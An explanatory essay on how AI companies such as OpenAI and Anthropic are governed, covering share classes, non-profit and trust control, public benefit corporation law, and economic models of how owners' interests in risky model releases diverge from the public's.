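# Democratic and public-interest governance of AI companies: non-profit boards, trusts, oversight committees and member control

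## Who controls a company: votes, boards and legal duties

In most companies, shareholders choose the directors, who are responsible for what the company does. Several developers of artificial intelligence (AI) do this differently. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit, and a charity still chooses the directors of its business. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, lets a trust elect most of its board, and the trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. Other schemes involve outside experts, employees, customers or ordinary citizens. All these arrangements rely on a guardian, a person or body with a role in the company whose job is to look after people who don't own it.

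How much a guardian can do depends on who holds the votes, which decisions the board leaves to managers, and who can go to court when somebody neglects a duty.

### Shares, votes and profits

A share can carry economic rights, which are claims on the company's profits and on its value in a sale, and control rights, most importantly the vote on who sits on the board. In the textbook company, every share has one vote and an equal claim on profits, so whoever has put in the most money has the most say. But a company can also issue several classes of shares, usually labelled by letter, each with a different mix of these rights.

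Meta, the owner of Facebook, has two classes of shares. Class A shares have one vote each and Class B shares have ten. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), sent to shareholders before their annual meeting, lists about 2,196 million Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, holds nearly all the Class B shares. His holding is about 13.5% of all shares but carries 3,418 million of the 5,620 million votes, or 60.8%. He could sell many of his shares and keep control. If one person holds all the ten-vote shares and everyone else holds one-vote shares, that person needs only a little over one eleventh of all shares, about 9%, to outvote the rest.

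Anthropic has taken the split much further. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before its first sale of shares to the public, describes five classes. Only one of them is for sale, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, pointed out. That is Class A, with one vote a share and an ordinary claim on profits. Class N shares, mostly in the hands of business partners, have the same claim on profits and almost no votes. The remaining three classes have votes and no economic rights at all:

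- Class T belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) and elects a majority of the directors.
- Class F is a single share that belongs to a company of the seven co-founders. It always has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, however many other shares exist.
- Class E goes to employees other than the co-founders, who can vote it on a few limited matters.

Someone who holds a vote-only share may also own ordinary shares, so whether they are disinterested depends on everything they own. People who own a company's capital have a common stake in its profits that people who are only affected by the company do not have. That stake is their ownership class interest ("class" here does not mean a class of shares), and the arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic are supposed to limit its influence.

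### Directors, chief executives and their duties

Shareholders elect a board of directors, usually once a year, but don't run the company themselves. The board hires the chief executive, can dismiss them, and approves large investments. Managers make the other decisions. Outside directors mostly have other jobs, meet a few times a year and depend on managers for information, so their right to ask for documents matters nearly as much as their right to vote.

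A company's board can normally dismiss the chief executive, but a founder can take that power away. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, absorbed his AI company xAI in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that only a vote of SpaceX's Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, and that Musk controls that vote. The Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* quotes Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, who called the provision "not common" because boards usually keep this power.

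Directors owe the company fiduciary duties of care and loyalty. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and pay attention before they decide, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the organisation and its purpose ahead of personal gain. In an ordinary American business corporation, courts generally take the company's interest to mean, ultimately, the interest of its shareholders. Directors still have considerable discretion, because judges rarely second-guess a decision that informed directors made in good faith. A board that held back a dangerous model for a year could defend the delay by citing the risk of lawsuits, new regulation and a ruined reputation. Its legal position would be weaker if it admitted that the delay would permanently cost shareholders money and that it had put the public first anyway.

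Standing is the legal right to bring a particular claim to court. Shareholders have standing to bring a derivative suit, in which they sue directors on the company's behalf. One such suit, over the harvesting of users' data at Meta, ended in a $190 million settlement in November 2025. NorthStar Asset Management's pension plan, a shareholder whose statement appears in the proxy, calls it the second-largest settlement of its type. The data belonged to Facebook's users, but being a user did not give anyone standing to bring that claim. Users would have had to sue under another law, such as a privacy statute.

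Stock exchanges generally want listed companies to have "independent" directors, meaning directors who are independent of management. Companies still want these directors to care about the share price. Alphabet, Google's parent, gave its ordinary outside directors $75,000 in cash and $350,000 in stock units for a year's service, and each of them must hold at least $1 million of its shares. The aim, according to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), is to "further align directors' interests with those of our shareholders". Investors regard that as good practice, but it should be less reassuring to anyone who hopes that independent directors will put public safety ahead of profit.

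### Other legal forms

Founders who want something other than an ordinary corporation can choose from several forms, and can combine them.

A non-profit has no owners. It may charge for its services, earn a surplus and own a business, but it may not pay that surplus to the people who control it, a rule called the non-distribution constraint. Many non-profits have a self-perpetuating board, whose members choose their own successors. In the United States, a state's attorney general can intervene when a charity departs from its purpose.

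A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with ordinary shareholders. Its directors must balance the shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public purpose in its charter. Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm, OpenAI Group, are both PBCs.

In an ordinary trust, trustees manage property for named people, who can sue if the trustees misbehave. A purpose trust serves a stated purpose instead, so somebody else needs the right to enforce it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a purpose trust that holds the company's Class T stock. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describe it as an attempt to "fine-tune the levers of corporate governance", but they were Anthropic's outside lawyers and so are not neutral.

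A foundation-owned company, such as Novo Nordisk, Bosch or Zeiss, is controlled by a charitable or self-owning foundation. The foundation can have control without owning most of the capital. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its charity, the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the business and the right to appoint the whole board, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27% but had no right to appoint directors.

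A cooperative belongs to its members, who may be its customers, workers or suppliers. Each member normally has one vote, regardless of how much capital they invested. Members still want something from the business, such as better pay or lower prices.

### From the vote to the release

Suppose a company has trained a powerful model, and its own tests suggest the model could help someone break into computer networks. Who decides whether the model goes on sale?

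The chain of control starts with the people who elect the directors, and these people differ considerably across the five companies below. The voting figures for Meta and for Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, date from April 2026. The SpaceX entry is based on the company's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and the Anthropic entry draws on Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).

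| Company | Who elects the board, late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director and can replace any of them | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | The LTBT elects four of seven directors; shareholders elect three, and the founders have 50.1% of those votes | Stokel-Walker |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Shareholders; the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have 52.7% of the votes | Alphabet |
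| Meta | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg has 60.8% of the votes | Meta |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Class B shareholders elect a majority, all shareholders the rest; Elon Musk controls both votes | SpaceX |

One or two founders can elect the whole board at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX. Musk had 85.1% of SpaceX's votes before its share sale, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). At OpenAI and Anthropic, someone other than the founders picks most of the directors.

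A guardian who holds enough votes can appoint and remove directors, which is a strong power but a slow one. A trust that dislikes how a launch went can replace directors afterwards, and that prospect may make them more careful beforehand, but the trust has no vote on the launch itself. The trust can also lose this power if the rules that grant it change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that Anthropic's founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the trust.

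Shareholders without a majority can mostly only make requests. In 2026 the National Legal and Policy Center, a Meta shareholder, requested a yearly report on the risks of improper data use in Meta's AI work, including the risks to public welfare. Meta's board called the report unnecessary and recommended a vote against it. NorthStar asked Meta to move to one vote per share, and says that 88% of outside shareholders backed the idea in 2025, but Meta still has shares that carry ten votes each. Even a director who loses an election may not leave at once. Under Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, the board "expects" that director to offer a resignation.

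A majority of directors can delay a release, require board approval for it, give a committee a veto, or replace a chief executive who wants to go ahead. One director out of seven who objects has much less power, but can demand the test results, argue against the release, and put the objection on record. A non-voting observer can read the board papers, listen to the discussion, and perhaps persuade someone.

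All of this assumes that the board gets to consider the release, which it may not. Stokel-Walker found it unclear from Anthropic's prospectus who has the final say over releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told him that he did not think he had seen "any explicit mandate" for deferring to the board. So even if the trust elects a majority of the board, the company may not have to consult the board on the question the trustees care about most.

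OpenAI has published more about this part of the chain. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and according to Stokel-Walker, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough. The advisory group therefore has no veto, but the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board, does. Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, the SSC can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

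There is some evidence that the committee uses its position. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign coalition, cites court testimony by the SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". The coalition treats this as the committee exercising its authority, which seems fair. But "sort of formally requested" is weaker than "ordered", and it leaves open what would have happened if management had refused. Kolter also said that the committee had many times asked for information or more data before its final review, and these requests can also delay a launch if the launch has to wait for that review.

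The engineers who test the model and put it on the servers often have the least formal authority over it, even though they know the most about it. They can warn their managers, refuse to do the work or resign, but if they own shares, a successful launch makes them richer.

Outside the chain of control, anyone with standing can sue. Shareholders can enforce directors' duties, and an attorney general can act against a charity. People whom the model might harm generally cannot enforce those duties and must wait for an injury that gives them their own claim. Lawsuits are also slow. A judge can sometimes block a model's release while a case proceeds, but the plaintiff would have to know about the release in advance.

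### Five questions for any guardian

1. Who appoints the guardians? Anthropic's founders helped to select the first trustees, and the trustees now elect their own successors, as loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, notes. Frazier thinks the founders' part in this could preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

2. What can they block? A veto over a release is a different thing from the right to replace directors next spring, and both are different from a right to give advice.

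3. What can they see? A guardian who learns about a model from the press release cannot stop it. Outsiders are worse off still. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed", because companies need not publish much.

4. What do they stand to gain? Directors may own shares, and so may staff. A charity can have a stake too: the OpenAI Foundation's 26% rises in value with the business, and it will receive significantly more equity if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years.

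5. Who can hold them to their duty? It might be a court, an attorney general, the shareholders or the members. If the only people with standing are shareholders, the guardian answers to the group it was meant to restrain.

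## How owners' interests part from the public's

An owner and a member of the public can agree on every fact about a release and still want different things, because they get different shares of the profit. Simple algebra shows how much their preferences can differ.

Suppose a release earns profit P and does harm D, counted in money, to people outside the company. Someone who receives a share s of the profit and bears a share h of the harm gains s × P and loses h × D. That person comes out ahead only when

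s/h > D/P

Suppose a release earns $10 billion in profit and does $50 billion of harm, spread evenly over 330 million people, roughly the population of the United States. The harm is five times the profit (D/P = 5), so on these figures alone society would be better off without the release. Each person bears about $152 of the harm. A citizen with an equal share of the company gets about $30 and so loses overall, while someone who owns 1% of the company bears the same $152 and gets $100 million. The ratio of a person's share of the profit to their share of the harm (s/h) is 1 for the citizen and 3.3 million for the 1% owner.

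In this example, the owner suffers the same harm as everyone else but still comes out ahead. A person doesn't have to be rich to be in the same position, because anyone whose share of the profit is more than $152 gains. If the company were Anthropic, which has about 13.3 billion shares, roughly 200 shares would be enough. They cost less than $17,000 at the November 2026 offer price of $83.

A person's interest matches society's when s equals h. Someone with no shares has a selfish reason to oppose any release that does some harm, even one that earns $10 billion and does $1 million of damage. So a guardian without a financial stake is also an imperfect judge, but would err on the side of caution.

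### Roemer's model of public bads

The economist John Roemer studied how ownership affects the amount of public bads a society puts up with, meaning harms that nobody can opt out of, such as pollution. *Limited Privatization in the Presence of Public Bads* (Roemer, 1993) compares two ways of handing state-owned companies to citizens. In ordinary privatisation, people can sell their shares for cash, and the rich can buy them up. In Roemer's "limited" version, everyone gets an equal holding and can trade shares only for coupons, not money, so ownership stays spread out.

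His reason for expecting less pollution is in a short model from his 1994 book *A Future for Socialism*, which Yunker (2003), in *Capital Wealth Inequality and Public Bads*, sets out and criticises. A household has income y and dislikes pollution B. Its well-being is

u = y − bB²

where b measures how much it minds pollution. Because B is squared, each extra unit is worse than the last. Income is a wage plus a share s of total profits, y = w(B) + sΠ(B). Wages and profits both rise with pollution, though by less and less. The household's favourite level of pollution is the point where one more unit would add as much to its income as it takes away in comfort:

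w′(B) + sΠ′(B) = 2bB

A larger s makes the left side larger, so a household with more shares prefers more pollution.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, each unit of pollution adds a constant $100 to every household's wage and $1 million to total profits, and b is 10. A household with no shares then wants 5 units of pollution, one with 0.01% of all shares wants 10, and one with 0.1% wants 55. Even the household without shares wants some pollution, because its wage depends on it. An employee with no shares in their AI company may favour a risky release for the same reason.

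Whether spreading ownership lowers the harm depends on who was deciding before. Roemer's conclusion holds only if large owners have political power roughly in proportion to their wealth. If they do, breaking up their holdings shifts power to people who want less pollution. But the equation also implies that people without shares would want more pollution if they were given some, so if they were already setting the limit, they would loosen it. The same thing happens with a release that earns $10 billion and does $8 billion of harm. A citizen without shares loses $24 and opposes it. With an equal share, the same citizen would also gain $30 and support it. Going ahead may well be the right decision, since the profit exceeds the harm, but it still increases the harm.

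Yunker argues that the model is too simple, because households can't choose their working hours and an extra dollar is worth as much to a billionaire as to a pauper. He built a more standard model in which one firm uses capital, labour and pollution to make goods, and households choose how much to work. When he gave the firm and the households Cobb-Douglas functions, a common textbook form, a household's share of capital had no effect on the pollution it preferred. This is because pollution then raises every household's income by the same percentage, and rich and poor households accept the same amount of pollution for the same percentage gain. With a more flexible form, a larger share of capital could raise or lower the pollution a household preferred, depending on how easily firms can replace one input with another and how readily households trade income for clean air.

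In Yunker's Cobb-Douglas case, rich people would pay far more than poor people to avoid the same pollution. That seems plausible for smog over a city where both live, but less so for harms that wealthy people can largely use their money to avoid, such as unemployment or fraud.

Wonnell (1998), in *Roemer and Market Socialism*, called the claim that Roemer's scheme would make voters greener "problematic". From the left, Hahnel complained in a review of Roemer's *A Future for Socialism* that Roemer gave no reason to expect companies under the scheme to handle pollution better than capitalist ones.

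### Owners with a conscience

The example so far assumes that every owner is perfectly selfish, and the result is sensitive to that assumption. The 1% owner gains $100 million from a release that costs other people $50 billion, or $500 for each dollar gained. An owner who gave a stranger's one-dollar loss more weight than losing a fifth of a cent themselves would reject the release. Most people probably care about strangers at least that much, which leaves the question of why a company owned by ordinary, decent people would still do the harm.

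Hart and Zingales (2017) argue in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* that a company should maximise its shareholders' welfare, which includes what they care about besides money. They were responding to Milton Friedman's view that a company should simply make money, which its shareholders can then spend on good causes if they like. That works when shareholders can undo the damage as cheaply as the company could have avoided it, but often they can't. For example, not burning coal is cheaper than cleaning the air afterwards. If shareholders would accept somewhat lower profits for much less pollution, a company that maximises its market value isn't doing what its owners want.

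In Hart and Zingales's model, as quoted in ProMarket, a person acts on his conscience "only if he feels responsible for the action in question". A bidder might offer to buy a clean company at a premium, planning to make it dirty and more profitable. One small shareholder would give up $10,000 to stop this if the decision were hers alone. But her shares have perhaps one chance in a thousand of deciding the outcome, so she gives the harm a weight of only $10 and sells for a $500 premium on her shares. The other shareholders reason the same way, and the takeover succeeds even though most of them dislike it.

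Directors expect this, so to keep their jobs they make the company dirty themselves before a bidder does. Many also believe that the law requires them to maximise the share price. Hart and Zingales call this process amoral drift.

Their preferred remedy is to let shareholders vote on company policy. A shareholder who votes for the clean policy gives up money only if that policy wins. Being one voter among thousands reduces her expected loss and the expected benefit by the same proportion, so she can vote for what she prefers. Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn’t Maximize Only Profits* adds that if shareholders care only about money, they will vote such proposals down. This limits the remedy, because people who own no shares get no vote, and their losses count only as much as shareholders care about them.

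The co-founders' Class F share blocks such a takeover at Anthropic, but it also makes the shareholder vote nearly useless. Lichtenberg quotes the company's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. Whether the company acts on conscience therefore depends on the co-founders and the trustees.

### The people who own AI companies

Founders, trusts and charities can limit ordinary shareholders' power and still face pressure for profit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that this pressure comes from staff and suppliers who have received shares, whom it calls "superstakeholders", and that OpenAI and Anthropic designed their safeguards against the wrong people.

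An employee on a plain salary mostly wants the company to survive and keep paying. They gain little from a gamble that might double the company's value, and they could lose their job if it fails. The same gamble is much more attractive to an employee paid in shares. Similarly, a supplier waiting for its bills to be paid prefers a cautious customer, but owning shares in that customer gives it a reason to prefer an ambitious one. These employees and suppliers also have more leverage than an ordinary shareholder because the company can't run without their work or their computers.

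In February 2024, OpenAI employees could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. The chapter's main example is the failed dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023, when staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's investor and supplier. The chapter acknowledges that its account of their motives is speculative. Staff might have backed Altman out of loyalty or because they thought the board had behaved badly, and their shares would also have given them a financial reason to support him.

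The sums at stake have grown enormously since then. Anthropic's seven co-founders together own 12.6% of the company, or about 1.8% each, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, put each founder's holding at about $20 billion on the day after trading began, and thousands of employees also became very rich. Amazon and Google own more than the founders do, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*.

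The table shows what each holder would get from an extra $10 billion of profit at the relevant company, and what say each has over the board. The OpenAI figures date from its reorganisation in October 2025.

| Holder | Share of the company | Part of an extra $10 billion | Say over the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each Anthropic co-founder | About 1.8% | $180 million | With the other six, 50.1% of the vote for three of seven directors |
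| Amazon | 14.6% of Anthropic | $1.46 billion | None |
| Google | 13.4% of Anthropic | $1.34 billion | None |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | About 5% | $500 million | None |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | None | Elects four of Anthropic's seven directors |
| Microsoft | Roughly 27% of OpenAI | $2.7 billion | None |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI | $2.6 billion | Appoints every director |

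Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares, though Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the pledges aren't legally binding. If they all keep their pledges, each would still own about 0.36% of the company and, in the example, would get $36 million from the release against $152 of harm. The pledges are generous and may reflect what the founders care about, but keeping them wouldn't move the founders to the other side of the s/h rule.

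Amazon and Google have further reasons to want Anthropic to grow, because they rent it computers and sell its models to their own customers for a fee. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Both companies also compete with Anthropic. Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic as saying that these overlapping roles create conflicts that are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

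Chipmakers have also bought shares. Seven technology companies bought $26 billion of non-voting shares alongside the public sale, and Google and Nvidia each took $10 billion of that, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of shares as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips, and it paid half of that money early.

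A supplier without votes can still influence a company through its contracts. Zinner estimates that Anthropic has about $70.7 billion in payments due in the twelve months after September 2026. A company with bills that large will find it hard to hold back a profitable model for a year, even if Amazon and Google apply no pressure. Zinner adds that the existence of contractual rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

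Charities are unusual owners. The OpenAI Foundation can't pay profits to its directors, so they don't gain as other owners do. But higher profits give the foundation more money for its causes, and its directors could easily believe that this good work justifies some risk. At the end of 2025 it held about $140.2 billion of OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion of rights to more, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave about $41 million in grants that year. In the example, the foundation would get $2.6 billion, which is about $8 per citizen if shared equally, compared with $152 of harm per citizen. The foundation would refuse the release if it compared these figures, but would approve it if it judged itself by the size of its endowment.

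*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers two other ways to pay staff. The first is share awards that grow when the company meets safety goals and shrink after accidents, so that a harmful release would cost staff money. But whoever measured safety would have great power over everyone's pay, and awards typically pay out after about three years, while some harms may take decades to appear. The second is to borrow from public-spirited investors, on terms that penalise the company if it abandons its mission, and pay staff in cash. There may not be enough such investors to fund an AI company.

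### The Marxist account of class interest

Marxists would accept much of this but say that it starts in the wrong place. Karl Marx defined classes by their position in production. Capitalists own the means of production, which today would include data centres, and live on profit. Workers own little except their ability to work, which they have to sell. He argued that profit comes from the gap between the value workers produce and the wages they receive, so the two classes have opposed interests even when a company harms nobody outside it (D is zero).

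In *Capital* (1867), Marx argues that an owner's character matters little. He treats the capitalist as capital in human form, forced by competition to pursue profit. A mill owner who shortened the working day out of kindness would lose business to one who didn't. Marx therefore expected owners to disregard workers' health unless society compelled them to protect it. He would likewise have expected an AI founder who sincerely fears the technology to release a model anyway if a rival would otherwise release one first.

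A charity or trust that controls one company doesn't escape this, since the company still has to compete for customers, staff and money. Marxists also expect owners to act together in politics to oppose rules that would reduce profits in general. They think better directors wouldn't be enough, and their remedy is common ownership, with production for need instead of profit.

Roemer came out of this tradition and drew a milder conclusion. Gray reports in *Harnessing the Market* that Roemer saw the unjust distribution of ownership as the ethical basis of the Marxist critique. Equal shares would correct that. Gray replies that this view is hardly different from John Rawls's egalitarian liberalism. A traditional Marxist would object that citizens with equal coupons still own companies that compete for profit, and that workers still take orders. Hahnel says Roemer admits that workers still take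 orders.

The Marxist account explains why well-meaning owners keep making similar choices, but it explains less well why the interests of owners as a class don't always prevail. Marx himself described at length how parliaments full of property owners passed laws that shortened the working day.

### Replies in defence of owners

Defenders of profit usually begin by noting that a company makes money by selling people things they want. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Roemer's Socialism* argues that without war, theft or slavery, the gains from owning firms are a reward for enterprise. This is a fair correction to the example, which left customers out. If the release is worth $60 billion to its users beyond what they pay, total benefits are $70 billion against $50 billion of harm, and blocking it would be a mistake. But the 1% owner gets $100 million whether users gain $60 billion or nothing.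 Profit is decent evidence that buyers like a product, but very weak evidence of how it affects people who never bought it.

Many investors own shares in almost every large company, mostly through pension and index funds. If an AI model damages other businesses, these investors lose money on those shares. Azar and Vives (2018) cite economic work going back to the 1980s on owners who take account of such effects between firms. Suppose an investor owns the same fraction of every company, and a fraction f of the harm D falls on company profits. The investor receives the same small share of the developer's profit P as of the other companies' loss f × D, so they gain from the release only if f is below P/D, which is 20% in the example. If a model helped criminals shut down banks and factories, f could easily exceed 20%, and diversified investors would want to stop its release.

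But much of the harm people worry about, such as lost privacy, doesn't reduce company profits, and lower wages may increase them. Azar and Vives point out that common ownership may amplify large firms' effect on prices and wages, which would hurt workers and customers. Diversified investors also aren't in charge at Anthropic, where seven people with most of their known wealth in one company hold the founders' share.

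Owners would die in a catastrophe too, so they wouldn't choose certain doom for profit, but they can still accept a much higher chance of it than the public would. Suppose the 1% owner would demand $10 billion to give up their life. For $100 million, they'd accept a 1% chance of death. A citizen with an equal share, who values their life at $10 million, would accept a risk of about three in a million for $30. The owner would therefore tolerate a risk more than 3,000 times as high, and the citizen would be exposed to it too.

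These figures somewhat overstate the case against owners, because another $100 million means little to someone who already has $20 billion. But an owner who expects a rival to release a similar model anyway will think that holding back barely reduces the danger. People sell and buy shares despite such risks. Anthropic's filing for its share sale warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Lichtenberg reported, and investors bought $81 billion of shares.

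Finally, the law can make the company pay for the harm. If courts or regulators charged it for a fraction t of the harm, the profit would fall to P − tD. In the example, charging for just over a fifth of the harm turns the profit into a loss, so even the largest owner wants the release stopped, without any shares being redistributed. This is the best of the replies, and it has worked tolerably well for many ordinary products. In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, Strine (2025) compares AI to earlier corporate technologies that could both improve lives and do massive harm, and looks to experience with them for lessons about rules inside and outside the company.

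But t has to be high in practice. If a company pays for all the harm it causes but victims win only one case in ten, t is about 10% and the example still yields $5 billion. Liability fails altogether when the harm is very large, because shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. The owners of a $1 trillion company lose the same amount whether it does $1 trillion of damage or $10 trillion. After a bad enough catastrophe, there would be no court to sue in. Rules that require tests or permission before a release avoid these problems, if legislators pass them. Roemer's worry applies here too, because people with large shareholdings also have money to spend on persuading legislators.

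### Sharing the profit and sharing control

If a few people receive too large a share of company profits, governments could give everyone a share. Roemer's *What is socialism today* (2019) describes a plan by the economist Giacomo Corneo, under which the state would buy company shares and eventually collect a sizeable part of corporate profits as public revenue. Alaska already does something similar with a fund that invests part of the state's oil income and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982.

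Interest in public ownership has grown recently in the United States. In February 2025 President Trump ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund. That August the government took about 10% of Intel, a chipmaker, largely in return for grants it had already promised. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. In October 2025 Anthropic listed national wealth funds with stakes in AI among the policies worth exploring, and in April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth.

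These plans might reduce inequality a lot, but they do much less to prevent harmful releases. A public fund that owned 10% of the company in the example would collect $1 billion, or about $3 a citizen, while the release would do $152 of harm to each. If the fund owned the whole company, each citizen would get $30 and still lose overall. When D is larger than P, sharing the profit differently can't make the release good for the average citizen. A non-voting stake also doesn't change the decision. If new shares for the fund diluted the 1% owner to 0.9%, that owner would get $90 million and would want the release just as much.

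People outside the country would be worse off still, since they'd bear part of the harm and get no dividend.

To stop the release, someone besides the owners has to share control. That control can come without a share of the profit, as with Anthropic's trust, or with one, as in a cooperative. Some scholars think AI companies have already gone too far in separating control from profit. In a paper described in Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026), Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School warn that unelected directors can override the interests of the people who supplied the capital. This hurts investors, and if the directors also serve the public badly, nobody gains. But investors can see the terms before they buy, and Anthropic's investors had little trouble accepting them.

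A government with voting shares would have mixed motives. It would have reason to vote against the release because its citizens bear the harm, but also reason to regulate the company leniently because its treasury gets the dividend. A government that taxes company profits already has a financial interest in them. The federal rate of 21% would bring in about $2.1 billion from the release in the example, more than the dividend on a 10% stake.

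Citizens also wouldn't cast the votes themselves. Norway's oil fund owns shares in thousands of companies, and its professional managers vote them under rules that the government and parliament set. A Norwegian who wanted an AI company to hold back a model would have to persuade politicians to change those rules, and even then the fund would have only a small minority of the company's votes.

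## The benefit corporation: a duty to balance, and who can enforce it

A company can give some protection to people who have no shares or votes by changing what its directors must consider. The public benefit corporation (PBC) is meant to do this. Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm are both PBCs. Like most large American companies, they are incorporated in Delaware, so the same short statute governs them.

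The public benefit corporation (PBC) is easy to confuse with the "benefit corporation", an older form that the non-profit B Lab developed. As Brakman Reiser explains in *A Tall Order* (2026), a benefit corporation must have the purpose of creating a general public benefit, whereas a Delaware PBC picks a specific one. B Lab also runs a separate, private scheme that certifies companies that meet its social and environmental standards.

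### What Delaware law requires

Under Delaware's corporate law (sections 361 to 368, *Public Benefit Corporations*), a public benefit corporation (PBC) is an ordinary for-profit company with some extra rules. Its charter must name at least one specific public benefit, which can be almost anything that helps somebody other than the shareholders. The statute's examples include artistic, medical, religious and technological effects.

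Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The company has already reworded this purpose once. Willison (2026) points out that in the 2021 charter it ended "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Both versions are so broad that a board could cite either to justify releasing a risky model or withholding it.

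Section 365 requires the board to balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects and the public benefit, but it sets no weights for them. A board that weighed harm and profit equally would refuse the release that earns $10 billion and does $50 billion of harm, but one that counted a dollar of harm as less than 20 cents of profit would approve it and could still say that it had balanced the two.

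A judge who hears a complaint about that decision doesn't redo the balancing. Directors who were informed and disinterested meet their duty unless their decision was one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board that read the safety tests and spent an afternoon debating them would probably count as informed.

A director can count as "disinterested" while having a large financial stake in the decision. Delaware amended the law in 2020 so that owning shares doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest when balancing, unless it would do so in an ordinary company (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2020). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sits on its board, and the law would normally treat him as disinterested even though he would get about $180 million from the release in the example. The rule is practical, because companies often pay directors in shares and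 few boards could otherwise make a protected decision. But the law therefore disregards share ownership, the interest most likely to tilt the balance.

Directors also face little personal financial risk. Delaware lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyal ones or ones made in bad faith. Since 2020, according to the National Law Review, a failure to balance doesn't count as bad faith by default. The default covers directors without a conflict of interest, and a charter can reverse it. A shareholder who won a case over a failure to balance might get a court order, but probably no money from the directors.

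At least every two years, a PBC must send its shareholders a statement on how well it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the results. The board chooses both the objectives and the standards. A charter can require a yearly statement, publication, or a check by an outside body, but the statute does not.

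Until 2020, a company needed the holders of two-thirds of its shares to approve becoming a PBC or ceasing to be one. The amendments cut this to a majority. They also ended the right of shareholders who opposed becoming a PBC to make the company buy them out at a price set by a judge. Shareholders with 40% of the votes could once stop a company from giving up PBC status, but now they can do so only if its charter gives them that power. At Anthropic, the co-founders' 50.1% of the general vote would be enough to end PBC status under the default rule, although the board would have to propose the change first.

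### Who can sue

Section 367 limits who can sue directors over the balance. One share is enough to bring most other suits against directors, but these plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if it is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less.

Anthropic (2026) sold its shares to the public at $83 each, so at that price the threshold is

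$2,000,000 ÷ $83 ≈ 24,097 shares

Shareholders can pool their holdings, so 241 people with 100 shares each would qualify. The offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), and 2% of that is about $30 billion. If Anthropic weren't listed, even a co-founder with 1.8% of the shares couldn't sue alone.

A campaign group with $2 million to invest could therefore buy enough shares to sue. In a derivative suit, it would normally need to have owned shares when the directors made the decision. It would also have to show that the directors were uninformed or had a conflict of interest, or that no sensible person would have agreed with them. An investor with as many shares could also sue the board for being too cautious, since profit is one of the three interests directors must balance.

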